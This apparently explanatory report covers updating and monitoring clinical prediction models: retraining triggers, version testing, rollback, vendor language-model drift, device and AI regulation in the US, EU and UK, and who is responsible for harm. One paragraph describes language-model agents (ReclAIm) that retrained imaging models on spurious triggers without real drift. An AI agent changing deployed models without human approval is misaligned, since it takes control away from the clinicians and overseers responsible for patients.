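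In *Implementation of a dynamic model updating pipeline provides a systematic process*, Tanner, Diaz-Ordaz and Keogh (2024) compared the two approaches over ten yearly rounds, using a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis, an inherited lung disease. In one process, they tried Bayesian updates every year and accepted the best if it improved at least one measure without making another clearly worse. In the other, they updated the model only if ranking ability fell by 2%, the Brier score rose by 0.01, the calibration intercept or slope was more than 0.1 from its ideal value, or a new input became available.

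The yearly process changed the model nine times. The triggered process changed it six times, three of them because of new inputs. Both did better overall than leaving the model alone. In the four years when no trigger fired, the unchanged model was slightly better calibrated than the one that changed every year. The two processes used different repair methods, so timing may not fully explain the difference. More sensitive triggers led to worse calibration, probably because some of the extra updates responded to chance variation.

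Frequent retraining is more practical when outcomes are known quickly. Predictions of admission from an emergency department can be checked within hours. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, the AUC of an unchanged model fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, and its average error in predicting daily bed needs rose from 2.7 to 10.6. The average error over the whole period was 2.6 with weekly retraining and 2.7 with monthly retraining, a difference that could be due to chance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found an AUC of 0.892 with quarterly retraining and 0.893 with half-yearly retraining, against 0.875 without any. In both studies, retraining improved performance, but the more frequent schedule added little or nothing.

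A retraining trigger is unreliable if it monitors the wrong signal. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a trigger based on changes in the data's distribution. On simulated data, financial data and web traffic, it came close to the accuracy of daily retraining with far fewer updates. It did much worse on heart tracings, because the relationship between the tracings and the diagnosis could change without setting off the trigger.

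Automated repair can also retrain models when there has been no drift. *ReclAIm* (Tzanis and Klontzas, 2025) describes a system of language-model agents that check imaging models and retrain them if any performance measure falls by more than 5%. The system retrained 8 of 18 models, but six of those eight came from datasets that the team had divided at random, not by date, so there was no drift over time to correct. The system checked several measures for each class of image, which made it likely that at least one would cross the limit. Tzanis and Klontzas say that people should still approve each update.

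For most hospital models, the evidence favours checking the model on a schedule and updating it when a trigger is met, with an extra review before any planned change in equipment, coding or treatment. A fixed retraining schedule suits models whose outcomes are plentiful and known quickly.

### Testing the new version

The new version needs testing on recent patients whose records were not used in the repair. The old and new versions should score the same patients, and the results should include calibration, performance at the threshold and workload, both overall and by group. In the study of surgery on veterans, updates helped some groups more than others.

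The team should also count the patients whose classification *flips*, meaning that only one of the two versions flags them. With the intercept correction described above and a threshold of 10%, everyone with an old score between 10% and 17% loses their alert and nobody gains one. With a refit, some patients gain an alert and others lose one, so two versions with the same sensitivity and the same number of alerts may differ in many of the patients they flag.

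Counting flips is also a more sensitive test than comparing two overall figures. Suppose the old version flagged 800 of 1,000 sepsis cases and the new one flags 815 of the same 1,000, gaining 30 and losing 15. If the versions were equally good, gains and losses among these 45 flips would be about equal, and the difference between them would have a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7. The actual difference of 15 is 2.2 standard deviations, and chance would produce a difference that large in only about 3% of such comparisons. If the same overall figures, 80% and 81.5%, had come from separate groups of patients, they could easily differ by chance. Clinicians can also read the 15 lost cases to see whether they share a cause.

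The comparison is fair only if staff did not act on the old version's alerts. If they did, the new version will look better than it is, because the resulting treatment prevented some events among patients whom only the old version flagged, but none among those whom only the new version would have flagged.

In the diabetes study, up to 7% of predictions flipped between one version and the next. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 4.2% of older children and 1.3% of younger ones. The team also found that models with nearly equal performance disagreed on 20% to 32% of predictions, so choosing among them by a tiny difference in AUC can decide which patients get help. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) instead selects the update with the highest weighted sum of AUC and agreement with the old model's ranking of patients. Giving agreement a heavy weight would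 be a mistake if the update was meant to correct that ranking.

### Releasing it and going back

After these tests, the new version should run silently on live data while the old one stays in use, unless the old one is unsafe. A few days may be enough to confirm that the software applies an intercept correction properly. A refit or a new input needs longer, because the live feed may differ from the research data. The rest of the software needs checking too. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, which describes the self-updating COVID-19 models mentioned earlier, points out that the method for filling in missing values may need updating along with the model.

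*High Time for Pathology AI* calls for a version record, approval by a responsible person, an audit trail and a plan for returning to the previous version. To be useful, the record should identify the weights, threshold, input processing and training dates, the reason for the change and the test results. Every score should be stored with the version number of the model that produced it. Otherwise, nobody can establish which version scored a patient, and people reading a monitoring chart may mistake the effect of the release for drift. The chart also needs a new baseline from the release date.

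Users need to be told about a new version because it can change a patient's score when the patient's condition has not changed. After the intercept correction, a patient whose predicted risk was 20% on Monday would show 12% on Tuesday, and a nurse could mistake the drop for recovery. A short message can give the release date, the reason for the change, the expected number of alerts and an example of how scores will differ. If the screen plots a patient's scores over time, the plot should mark the date of the change or show the earlier scores recalculated with the new version.

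The team should keep the old version ready to run until the new one has been shown to work, and should decide beforehand what result would make them go back. Rotalinti and colleagues note that predetermined change control plans, which the next section covers, include steps for reversing a harmful update. Going back may be impossible if the data feed has changed and the old version can no longer process its inputs. It may also be unwise, since the old version had a fault that prompted the update. In either case, the fallback is to switch off the model and return to ordinary checks.

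### Classifiers built on a supplier's language model

Some classifiers send a patient's notes or messages to a language model that another company runs. The hospital or app operator writes the instructions and sets the threshold, but the supplier controls the weights. An update that improves the model for most customers can make it worse at this task, and the supplier can also retire the model. Scores can therefore drift overnight even if the patients, the inputs and the operator's own software have not changed.

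An operator can reduce this risk by requesting a fixed, dated version, where the supplier offers one, instead of a name that always points to the newest model. It should also keep a private set of past records with known outcomes, and run the classifier on them regularly and before any switch. In a set of 500 records, an old and a new model that are each right on 90% could still give different answers on as many as 100. Language models can also give different answers to the same input, so the operator first needs to measure how often the old version's answers change between runs. If 2% change between runs and 12% differ between the old and new versions, most of the difference comes from the change of model.

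The developer may need to reset the instructions, threshold and calibration for the new model, because a stated risk of 30% from one model may not mean the same as 30% from another. Some classifiers use the language model only to turn text into a list of numbers, then apply their own weights to those numbers. If the new model produces different numbers, the developer has to fit the weights again.

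Changes the operator makes also count as new versions. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) classifies 48 ways to change a trained model's behaviour. Some of these, such as giving the model new instructions or new documents to consult, leave its weights untouched. The paper suggests describing each change by what it alters, why, with what data, how long it lasts and how much of the model it affects. Rewording one instruction can change as many classifications as refitting the model, so it should go through the same tests.

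A supplier's retirement of a model is hardest to manage when outcomes take a long time to observe. If the supplier gives three months' notice and the model predicts hospital admission within a year, no new prediction will have a full year of follow-up before the switch. The operator can still test the replacement on old records, but only if it kept the original text and has permission to use it. The contract should therefore guarantee enough notice for testing and a period when both versions are available. If the model's weights can be downloaded, the operator can avoid forced retirement by running the same copy for as long as its hardware and software allow, but the model will still go out of date as patients, care and language change.

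## What the law requires after a model is on the market

Repairing a deployed model can require a regulator's permission. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, medical device law assigns most monitoring duties to the developer, which it calls the manufacturer, and far fewer to the hospital. These duties apply only if the software legally counts as a medical device, and many predictive models do not. Some anti-discrimination rules, which are separate from device law, bind hospitals directly.

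The table lists the main duties under device law. A *notified body* is an organisation that an EU country authorises to certify devices, and Great Britain has similar *approved bodies*.

| | Who monitors | What they must report, and how fast | When a change needs new approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer | Manufacturer: deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions within 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection. Hospital: deaths and serious injuries within 10 working days | The change alters the intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and no authorised plan covers it |
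| European Union | The manufacturer, under a written plan | Serious incidents within 15 days, 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health, and 2 for a serious public health threat | The change could affect safety or performance, for devices that a notified body certifies |
| Great Britain | The manufacturer, under a written plan | The same limits as in the EU | The change is significant, for devices that an approved body certifies |

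### Which software counts as a device

The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists software that US law exempts from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), including software for running a health facility, keeping electronic records and encouraging a healthy lifestyle. Some decision-support software for health professionals is also exempt if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves. This last exemption does not cover apps that give treatment advice directly to patients.

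In 2022 the FDA said that software giving a risk score for a specific disease did not qualify for the exemption. It deleted that statement in January 2026, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the new guidance gives examples of risk scores the agency does not intend to regulate, such as one that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic data.

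The FDA calls this approach *enforcement discretion*. The product is still legally a device, but the agency chooses not to enforce the rules, and FDA Law Blog notes that the agency could later decide to enforce them. Software that predicts a time-critical event remains a focus of FDA oversight, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). A sepsis alert is therefore much more likely to face device rules than a score for long-term heart risk, even if both use the same kind of model.

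Whether a wellness product is regulated as a medical device depends more on the developer's claims than on the technology. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) describes the legal exclusion for software that is intended only to support a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. An app that estimates stress from wristband data and suggests an earlier bedtime can fall outside device law. If its developer advertised the same estimate as a way to detect depression, the app would probably be a device.

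A middle group of products links a healthy lifestyle to a lower risk of a chronic disease. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that the FDA applies enforcement discretion to low-risk products of this kind, and notes that the 2026 guidance does not specifically address AI. The guidance also extended enforcement discretion to non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, oxygen saturation or blood glucose. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) lists conditions, including that the results serve only wellness purposes and do not replace an authorised medical device.

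A wellness app can therefore estimate millions of people's moods for years without device law requiring anyone to check its accuracy. Consumer protection law still forbids false claims about that accuracy, but it does not require the company to look for drift. School software that scans pupils' messages for signs of self-harm is in a similar position if its developer sells it as a safety product.

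EU and UK device law also covers software intended for a medical purpose and excludes general wellness software. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer emotions from biometric data in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban could cover a system like the wristband model of pupils' emotional engagement described earlier. It generally would not cover software that analyses only the text pupils type, because ordinary text is not biometric data.

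Models that hospitals build for their own patients don't fit these categories well. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises an opinion piece in which Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should write specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, rather than treat them as commercial devices or leave them unregulated. EU law already partly addresses the problem by exempting devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from many requirements, on conditions that include reviewing experience from their use and correcting problems.

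### Monitoring and reporting in the United States

American device manufacturers must run a quality system, which includes handling complaints and investigating and correcting faults. Since 2 February 2026, the FDA's quality system rule has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for device makers (*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*). The standard requires companies to collect feedback on devices in use, but it does not require them to recalculate a prediction model's sensitivity or calibration each year. The FDA can order a surveillance study of a particular higher-risk device, but it has no general rule requiring such studies for AI.

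The duty to report incidents depends on someone noticing that the device may have contributed to harm. If a failed data feed stops a sepsis alert and a patient dies, the death may look to staff like an ordinary death from sepsis. Miscalibration is even harder to notice, because no single patient's record can show it.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA that the reporting form has categories such as malfunction, injury and death but no details on risks specific to AI, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. The association wants the form to reflect problems such as bias and drift.

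A separate federal rule covers some models that fall outside device law. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including how they monitor accuracy and fairness over time. A hospital could use this information to question the supplier of its readmission score. But in December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement as part of a deregulation programme.

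### Predetermined change control plans

Device law is based on the assumption that a product stays much the same after approval. A manufacturer must normally apply again before making a significant change. But drift in the patient population does not by itself require an application, so repairing a model can involve more paperwork than leaving it alone.

A *predetermined change control plan* reduces this problem. The manufacturer describes future changes, and how it will test them, in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

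- The *description of modifications* specifies what the manufacturer may change.
- The *modification protocol* sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how users will learn of the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests control the risks.

The FDA's 2024 version of the guidance describes a hypothetical intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and tell users. If the new model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot advertise that ability without a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

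A manufacturer can also break its plan while making a change that the plan lists. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so the company must submit a new application. Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA may seize it or seek a court order.

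Comparing each new version with the original device prevents the series of small, individually acceptable declines described earlier. The guidance's questions for manufacturers also cover monitoring after release, changes in performance for subgroups, and whether they have a plan to return to an earlier version. These are recommendations, and the FDA accepts other approaches that satisfy the law.

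In 2024, for example, the FDA authorised Fibresolve together with a change plan. The software analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues tested version 2 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026). Version 2 adds age, sex and a measure of lung capacity to the scan, and if any of these three is missing, the software uses version 1. The plan required evidence that neither sensitivity nor specificity had fallen by 10 percentage points or more.

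| 300 patients, 83 with the disease | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although it detected only three more patients with the disease and raised three fewer false alarms, differences that could be due to chance. The generous margin would have allowed a true fall in sensitivity from 41% to just above 31%, a loss of nearly a quarter of the cases version 1 detects. The test also reused the original study's 300 patients, whose data registries and trials collected between 2005 and 2018. This makes the comparison between versions precise, but it cannot show whether either version still works on today's patients and scanners.

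*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues found authorised predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) for only 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. About 72% of the plans reported a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. The most common way to notify users was to change the labelling or instructions, so a nurse who doesn't reread the instructions could miss an update. Only 30% of the plans with a notification method used direct correspondence.

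*Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 imaging devices with such plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, since manufacturers can keep trade secrets out of the summaries, but a hospital choosing between two products cannot use the summaries to compare them on either point. For about a quarter of the devices, the FDA's database did not match the device's summary, and the researchers had to resolve the difference by hand.

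### What the FDA is planning

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covers performance measures, monitoring tools, data sources, triggers for closer evaluation, user behaviour and barriers to this work. The agency was especially interested in methods already used at scale in clinics. It said the request proposed no change in policy, so the request created no new duty.

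Congress separately told the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee AI devices after deployment. The report was due 90 days after the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 became law. The Congressional Research Service says there is still disagreement over whether the existing powers are enough.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), the patient safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse at least 12 months of data, and publish interactive dashboards and evaluation reports. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system. According to Health Data Management, ECRI's chief executive described it more modestly in November as work with hospitals to develop an evaluation framework.

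The contract could provide comparisons across hospitals, which single sites cannot make. But hospitals that volunteer probably monitor their models better than others do, so the results may be too favourable. ECRI also now accepts reports about AI through its existing network for reporting device problems, but none of these arrangements requires a hospital or developer to measure anything.

The FDA's next formal step is likely to be guidance. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, include finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life and drafting guidance on generative AI. The lifecycle guidance has been in draft since January 2025 and, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, discusses plans for detecting data drift and responding to safety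 problems after release. The final version will still be advisory, but manufacturers usually follow FDA guidance because the agency's reviewers follow it.

### The European Union

EU device law requires every manufacturer to collect and analyse data on each of its devices throughout the device's life. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment falls into a class that a notified body must certify. For these devices, the manufacturer must also write a safety report every one or two years, depending on the risk.

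In two respects, EU law fits prediction models better than the American form does. Its definition of an incident includes a deterioration in a device's performance, so a measured fall in accuracy could count before it has harmed anyone. Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of benefit and risk. A gradual increase in missed cases could meet that test, but someone would have to count them to show it.

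The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI medical devices that need a notified body, as well as some uses that the Act lists itself, such as emergency patient triage and pricing health insurance. The Act calls the developer the *provider* and separates its duties from the deployer's:

| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Run a monitoring plan and analyse performance throughout the system's life | Follow the instructions and monitor the system's operation |
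| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign trained people to oversee it |
| Test for bias and manage the quality of training data | Make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Correct faults and report serious incidents | Stop using a system that appears dangerous, and tell the provider and authorities |
| Design the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

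A hospital therefore cannot leave everything to its supplier. The hospital controls inputs such as laboratory test codes, so if its laboratory changes a code, it has to make sure the input still suits the model. Device law already covers the reporting of injuries, so to avoid duplicate reports, the Act limits incident reporting for medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination.

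A *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and described in its technical documents, as an American change plan does. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed these descriptions must be. It also finds no direct equivalent of "substantial modification" in device law, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update by two different tests.

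A deployer that substantially modifies a system can become its provider. Correcting a model's intercept within limits the developer documented should not have this effect. But a hospital that refits the model on local patients without the developer's agreement could become the provider, and would then have to meet the provider's duties for the whole system.

The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start date for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, and the start date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act itself from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would stop most of the high-risk rules from applying directly to medical devices. Manufacturers would still have the monitoring duties in device law, which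 already apply.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain strengthened its monitoring rules for medical devices on 16 June 2025. The new rules cover devices that manufacturers supply from that date, including those with the European CE mark. Manufacturers must have a written surveillance plan, review the data regularly and, for higher-risk devices, produce periodic safety reports. They must also report statistically significant increases in incidents. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

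These duties matter especially for software because much of it is still in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers certify their own products. The government plans to move more software into higher classes, so that an independent body would check it before sale. In September 2025 the medicines regulator, the MHRA, set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Its call for evidence covered how to keep patients safe as AI systems change and how to divide responsibility between companies, health organisations and clinicians.

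Rotalinti and colleagues, writing for the MHRA's expert group, note that emerging guidance gives manufacturers the main responsibility for monitoring drift. Regulators check, through audits and other means, that manufacturers have suitable systems, but do not usually monitor devices continuously themselves. How often to monitor depends on the product. A model trained on limited data in a fast-changing clinic may need many more updates than one trained on a large, stable dataset.

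Health organisations in England must also assess and manage the risks of the health software they deploy, including after it goes live, under the NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160. The standard does not prescribe accuracy measures, but a hospital that lists the model going out of date as a hazard must record how it controls that hazard.

### Rules against discrimination in the United States

The main American rule for decision tools is 45 CFR 92.210, part of the regulations under the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health organisations that receive money from the federal health department, including almost every hospital. They must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support clinical decisions. The rule covers paper checklists as well as AI tools, whether or not the FDA regulates them.

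Since 1 May 2025 the rule has also required organisations to make reasonable, continuing efforts to find the tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination. Whether an effort is reasonable depends partly on the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, and what the developer told it.

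The duty to search has a large gap, because a model can treat groups differently without using their characteristics. A hospital that searched for tools that use race would have missed the cost-based model described earlier. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but the hospital would have had to measure the model's results by group to discover the problem.

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the regulations' protections against discrimination by gender identity but left the rest of the rule on decision tools in place. Whether agencies will enforce it is less certain. Most unfairness in prediction models arises through *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another, and an executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on it.

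State laws vary widely. California requires health insurers that use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary to apply the tool fairly, periodically review its performance and outcomes, and revise it to improve accuracy. This review requirement comes closer to a legal duty to monitor for drift than anything in 45 CFR 92.210. Texas bans developing or deploying AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully, but under its law a disparate impact alone does not prove intent, so a fairness gap that grew unnoticed would not breach it. Colorado passed a broader law on discrimination by AI in 2024 but has since postponed and revised it.

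### Equality and data protection law in Europe

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 forbids *indirect discrimination*, in which a general practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A single alert threshold that misses more cases among women could be an example. The hospital would have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as keeping false alarms manageable. EU law has similar rules on race and sex discrimination in health services, but protection against discrimination by age, disability or religion outside employment depends more on national law.

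Setting a different threshold for each racial group is legally riskier. If the system doesn't raise an alert for a patient because of their race, British courts could treat this as *direct discrimination*, which a good aim cannot justify. American hospitals face a similar risk when they use race to decide who gets help. Adding the missing clinical information, or choosing a new threshold for everyone, is usually safer than writing race into the alert rule.

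Public bodies in Britain also have a continuing duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not properly checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept details of the training data confidential. The same duty applies to NHS hospitals, so a supplier's assurance may not be enough for them either.

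Testing a model for bias requires data on which groups people belong to, and data protection law restricts the most sensitive kinds. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it forbid using data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Age and sex are not in this category, so comparing a model's results by sex is legally simpler than comparing them by ethnicity.

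An exception in UK law lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of treatment, but not to make decisions about the individuals concerned. Under this exception, a hospital could use ethnicity data to compare a sepsis model's sensitivity between ethnic groups, but not to change one patient's score.

An exception in the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete them afterwards. The exception does not cover deployers, although they often hold the patients' records. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending it to them. Without the exception, a hospital needs another legal basis, such as a national law on managing health services.

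Data protection law can also require monitoring. Rotalinti and colleagues cite guidance in which the UK's Information Commissioner's Office treats drift as a risk to fairness as well as to clinical safety. If a model becomes inaccurate for one group and harms its members without justification, continuing to process their data may be unlawful. This also applies to wellness apps that handle personal data, even when they are not medical devices.

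### Whether the rules ask too little

The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause. Recalls this early suggest that testing before sale missed existing faults.

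Recalls are a poor measure of drift, however, because a company can recall a device only after someone has found a fault in it. The other 890 devices may have worked well, or nobody may have checked. A system built mainly on complaints and incident reports has the same weakness.

In *Sharp focus* (2026), Harvey observes that the UK, the EU and the US all spent 2026 moving oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use. Harvey argues that this shift will benefit patients only if monitoring is properly enforced and funded.

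### Whether the rules cost too much

Device companies argue that their existing duties are enough. In replies to the FDA summarised by RAPS, the trade groups AdvaMed and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association opposed a separate monitoring system for AI, pointing to existing requirements to collect feedback, handle complaints and correct faulty products. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs and other real-world data. The trade groups represent the companies that would pay for new rules, but they are right that a second system could duplicate work without making patients safer.

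ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* argues that the growing burden of surveillance after sale makes it harder for new companies to enter the market and concentrates the market. A start-up with three customers can't spread the cost of a monitoring team the way a large company serving hundreds of hospitals can. With fewer developers, hospitals would have fewer alternatives when a model deteriorates.

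In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, Coleman (2025) proposes concentrating AI-specific surveillance on devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Ordinary device rules would cover the rest. Deciding which models are predictable is difficult. A fixed regression always gives the same answer for the same inputs, but its predictions can become dangerously wrong when care changes, as happened with the heart surgery score. Any test of predictability should therefore consider how quickly the patients and their care may change, as well as how the software behaves.

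With that correction, targeting would answer much of both complaints. Regulators could require developers of models whose errors can kill to publish each version's sensitivity, positive predictive value and calibration once a year, using data from a sample of hospitals. An audit like the one at Stanford described earlier would be a small expense for a product used in hundreds of hospitals. A tool that only sets the order of routine phone calls could go without such an audit. Getting outcome data from the hospitals would be harder, because current device law makes the developer responsible for monitoring, but the hospitals hold the records.

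## Who answers for harm after deployment

Suppose a company sells a sepsis model to 20 hospitals. One hospital tests it before launch and finds that it detects 80% of sepsis cases, both overall and among patients over 80. Two years later a nearby hospital closes, and the first hospital begins to receive frail patients from nursing homes in that area. Older people with sepsis often have no fever, one of the signs the model relies on most. The model now detects only 60% of cases among patients over 80, who account for 100 of the hospital's 500 cases a year. The overall detection rate falls only to 76%, and the hospital's monthly report doesn't break that figure down by age.

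Six months after the closure, an 84-year-old man arrives from a nursing home, confused but without a fever. The model gives him a risk of 4%, below the 10% threshold, so no alert fires. A doctor attributes the confusion to dementia, and the man gets antibiotics nine hours late. He dies, and his daughter wants to know who is responsible.

### What each party knew and could do

| | Knew | Could see | Could change |
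|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its training data had few nursing-home residents, and another customer had reported a similar fall | Scores from all 20 hospitals, but outcomes from only three | The model, its instructions and the warnings to customers |
| Hospital | The nearby hospital had closed, and its own patients had changed | Outcomes by age, if anyone had analysed them | The threshold, the nurses' routine checks and whether to use the model for this group |
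| Doctor | The man was confused and came from a nursing home | One low score, with nothing about the model's record in his age group | The diagnosis and treatment |
| Regulator | The results of tests before approval | Incident reports, but nobody had sent any | Whether the company could sell the model, and with what warnings |

The developer knew about the weakness and the hospital knew about the closure, but nobody knew about both. The doctor had the most control over this patient's care but was the least likely to notice a pattern.

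The hospital could have found the problem itself. In six months it treated about 50 patients over 80 with sepsis, and the model caught about 30 of them instead of the expected 40. A shortfall that large would very rarely happen by chance.

### Four grounds for holding someone responsible

Responsibility can mean deserving blame, having a duty to fix the problem or having to pay for the harm. These can fall on different people. A company may owe compensation for a defect that no reasonable employee could have prevented, and a hospital may have a duty to repair a failure it did not cause.

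The argument from *control* is that whoever could have prevented the harm is responsible for it. In 1970, the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made an economic version of this argument, that the cost of accidents should fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. In the invented case, an analysis by age would have taken the hospital a few hours. The weakness of this argument is that people can choose to give up control, as a developer does when it stops supporting its model and can no longer fix it.

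*Foreseeability* places responsibility on whoever could have expected the harm. The hospital knew that its patients had changed, and the developer knew that the model performed poorly on such patients. If only actual knowledge counted, an organisation could avoid responsibility by never checking its model. The standard therefore has to include what a careful organisation would have found out.

Under the *benefit* principle, those who gain from the model should pay for the harm it causes. The developer earns licence fees, and the hospital may save staff time. This is a good argument about who should pay but a poor one about who is to blame, since earning money from a model is not wrong in itself. A university that published a carelessly built model for free would also owe nothing under this principle.

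One way to assign responsibility is by *role*, meaning the duties that people accept with a job. A doctor owes each patient a proper examination whatever a score shows, and a hospital owes all its patients safe systems. But the powerful often define the roles. If a contract makes the clinician responsible for every final decision, the clinician answers for errors they had no way to detect. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

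### Harm to which many people contribute

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", the difficulty of finding anyone who is responsible for a result when many people contribute to it. The invented case can take two forms that need different answers.

In one version of the case, any single party could have prevented the missed alert. The hospital would have lowered the threshold for older patients if the developer had warned its customers, or if the hospital had analysed its own results by age. Each failure was therefore a cause of the missed alert, and no party is less responsible because others also failed.

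In the other form, no single party could have prevented the harm. Suppose the developer sent no warning, and nobody at the hospital read the inbox where it would have arrived. The developer can argue that a warning would have gone unread, and the hospital can argue that there was no warning to read. If both arguments succeed, nobody answers for a death that they could easily have prevented together. The best protection is to name, before launch, one person at the developer who must send warnings and one at the hospital who must acknowledge them. Each can then be held responsible for their own duty, whatever the other did.

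### Developers or hospitals

The case for putting the main responsibility on developers is that they can collect data from many hospitals and have access to the model itself. If all 20 hospitals shared their outcomes, and each had as many older patients with sepsis as this one, the developer would see about 167 such cases a month. This hospital needs 20 months to see that many. Only the developer knows what the training data lacked, and it can repair the model once for everyone, while 20 hospitals working separately would each have to discover the fault.

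The argument for holding hospitals responsible is that they know local conditions and choose how to use the model. The change happened at one of 20 sites, so average sensitivity for older patients across all of them would have fallen only from 80% to 79%. The hospital knew about the closure the day it happened. It had chosen to use the model, set the threshold and decided how far nurses could rely on the alerts, and it could have stopped using them for older patients that afternoon. It also holds the outcome data, and Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues warn that such data silos may limit monitoring across organisations.

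Neither the hospital nor the developer can keep a classifier fair alone, so they have to share the responsibility. The hospital has the outcomes and group data needed to measure a fairness gap. Closing the gap may require more training data from the disadvantaged group, a new input or a refit, which usually only the developer can provide. The hospital should decide which gap matters most, because that is a judgement about its own patients, but the developer's choice of outcome and inputs has already limited the options. It is reasonable to make the developer responsible for a minimum performance in every group the product is sold for, and the hospital responsible for measuring performance in those groups and not relying on the model where it falls short.

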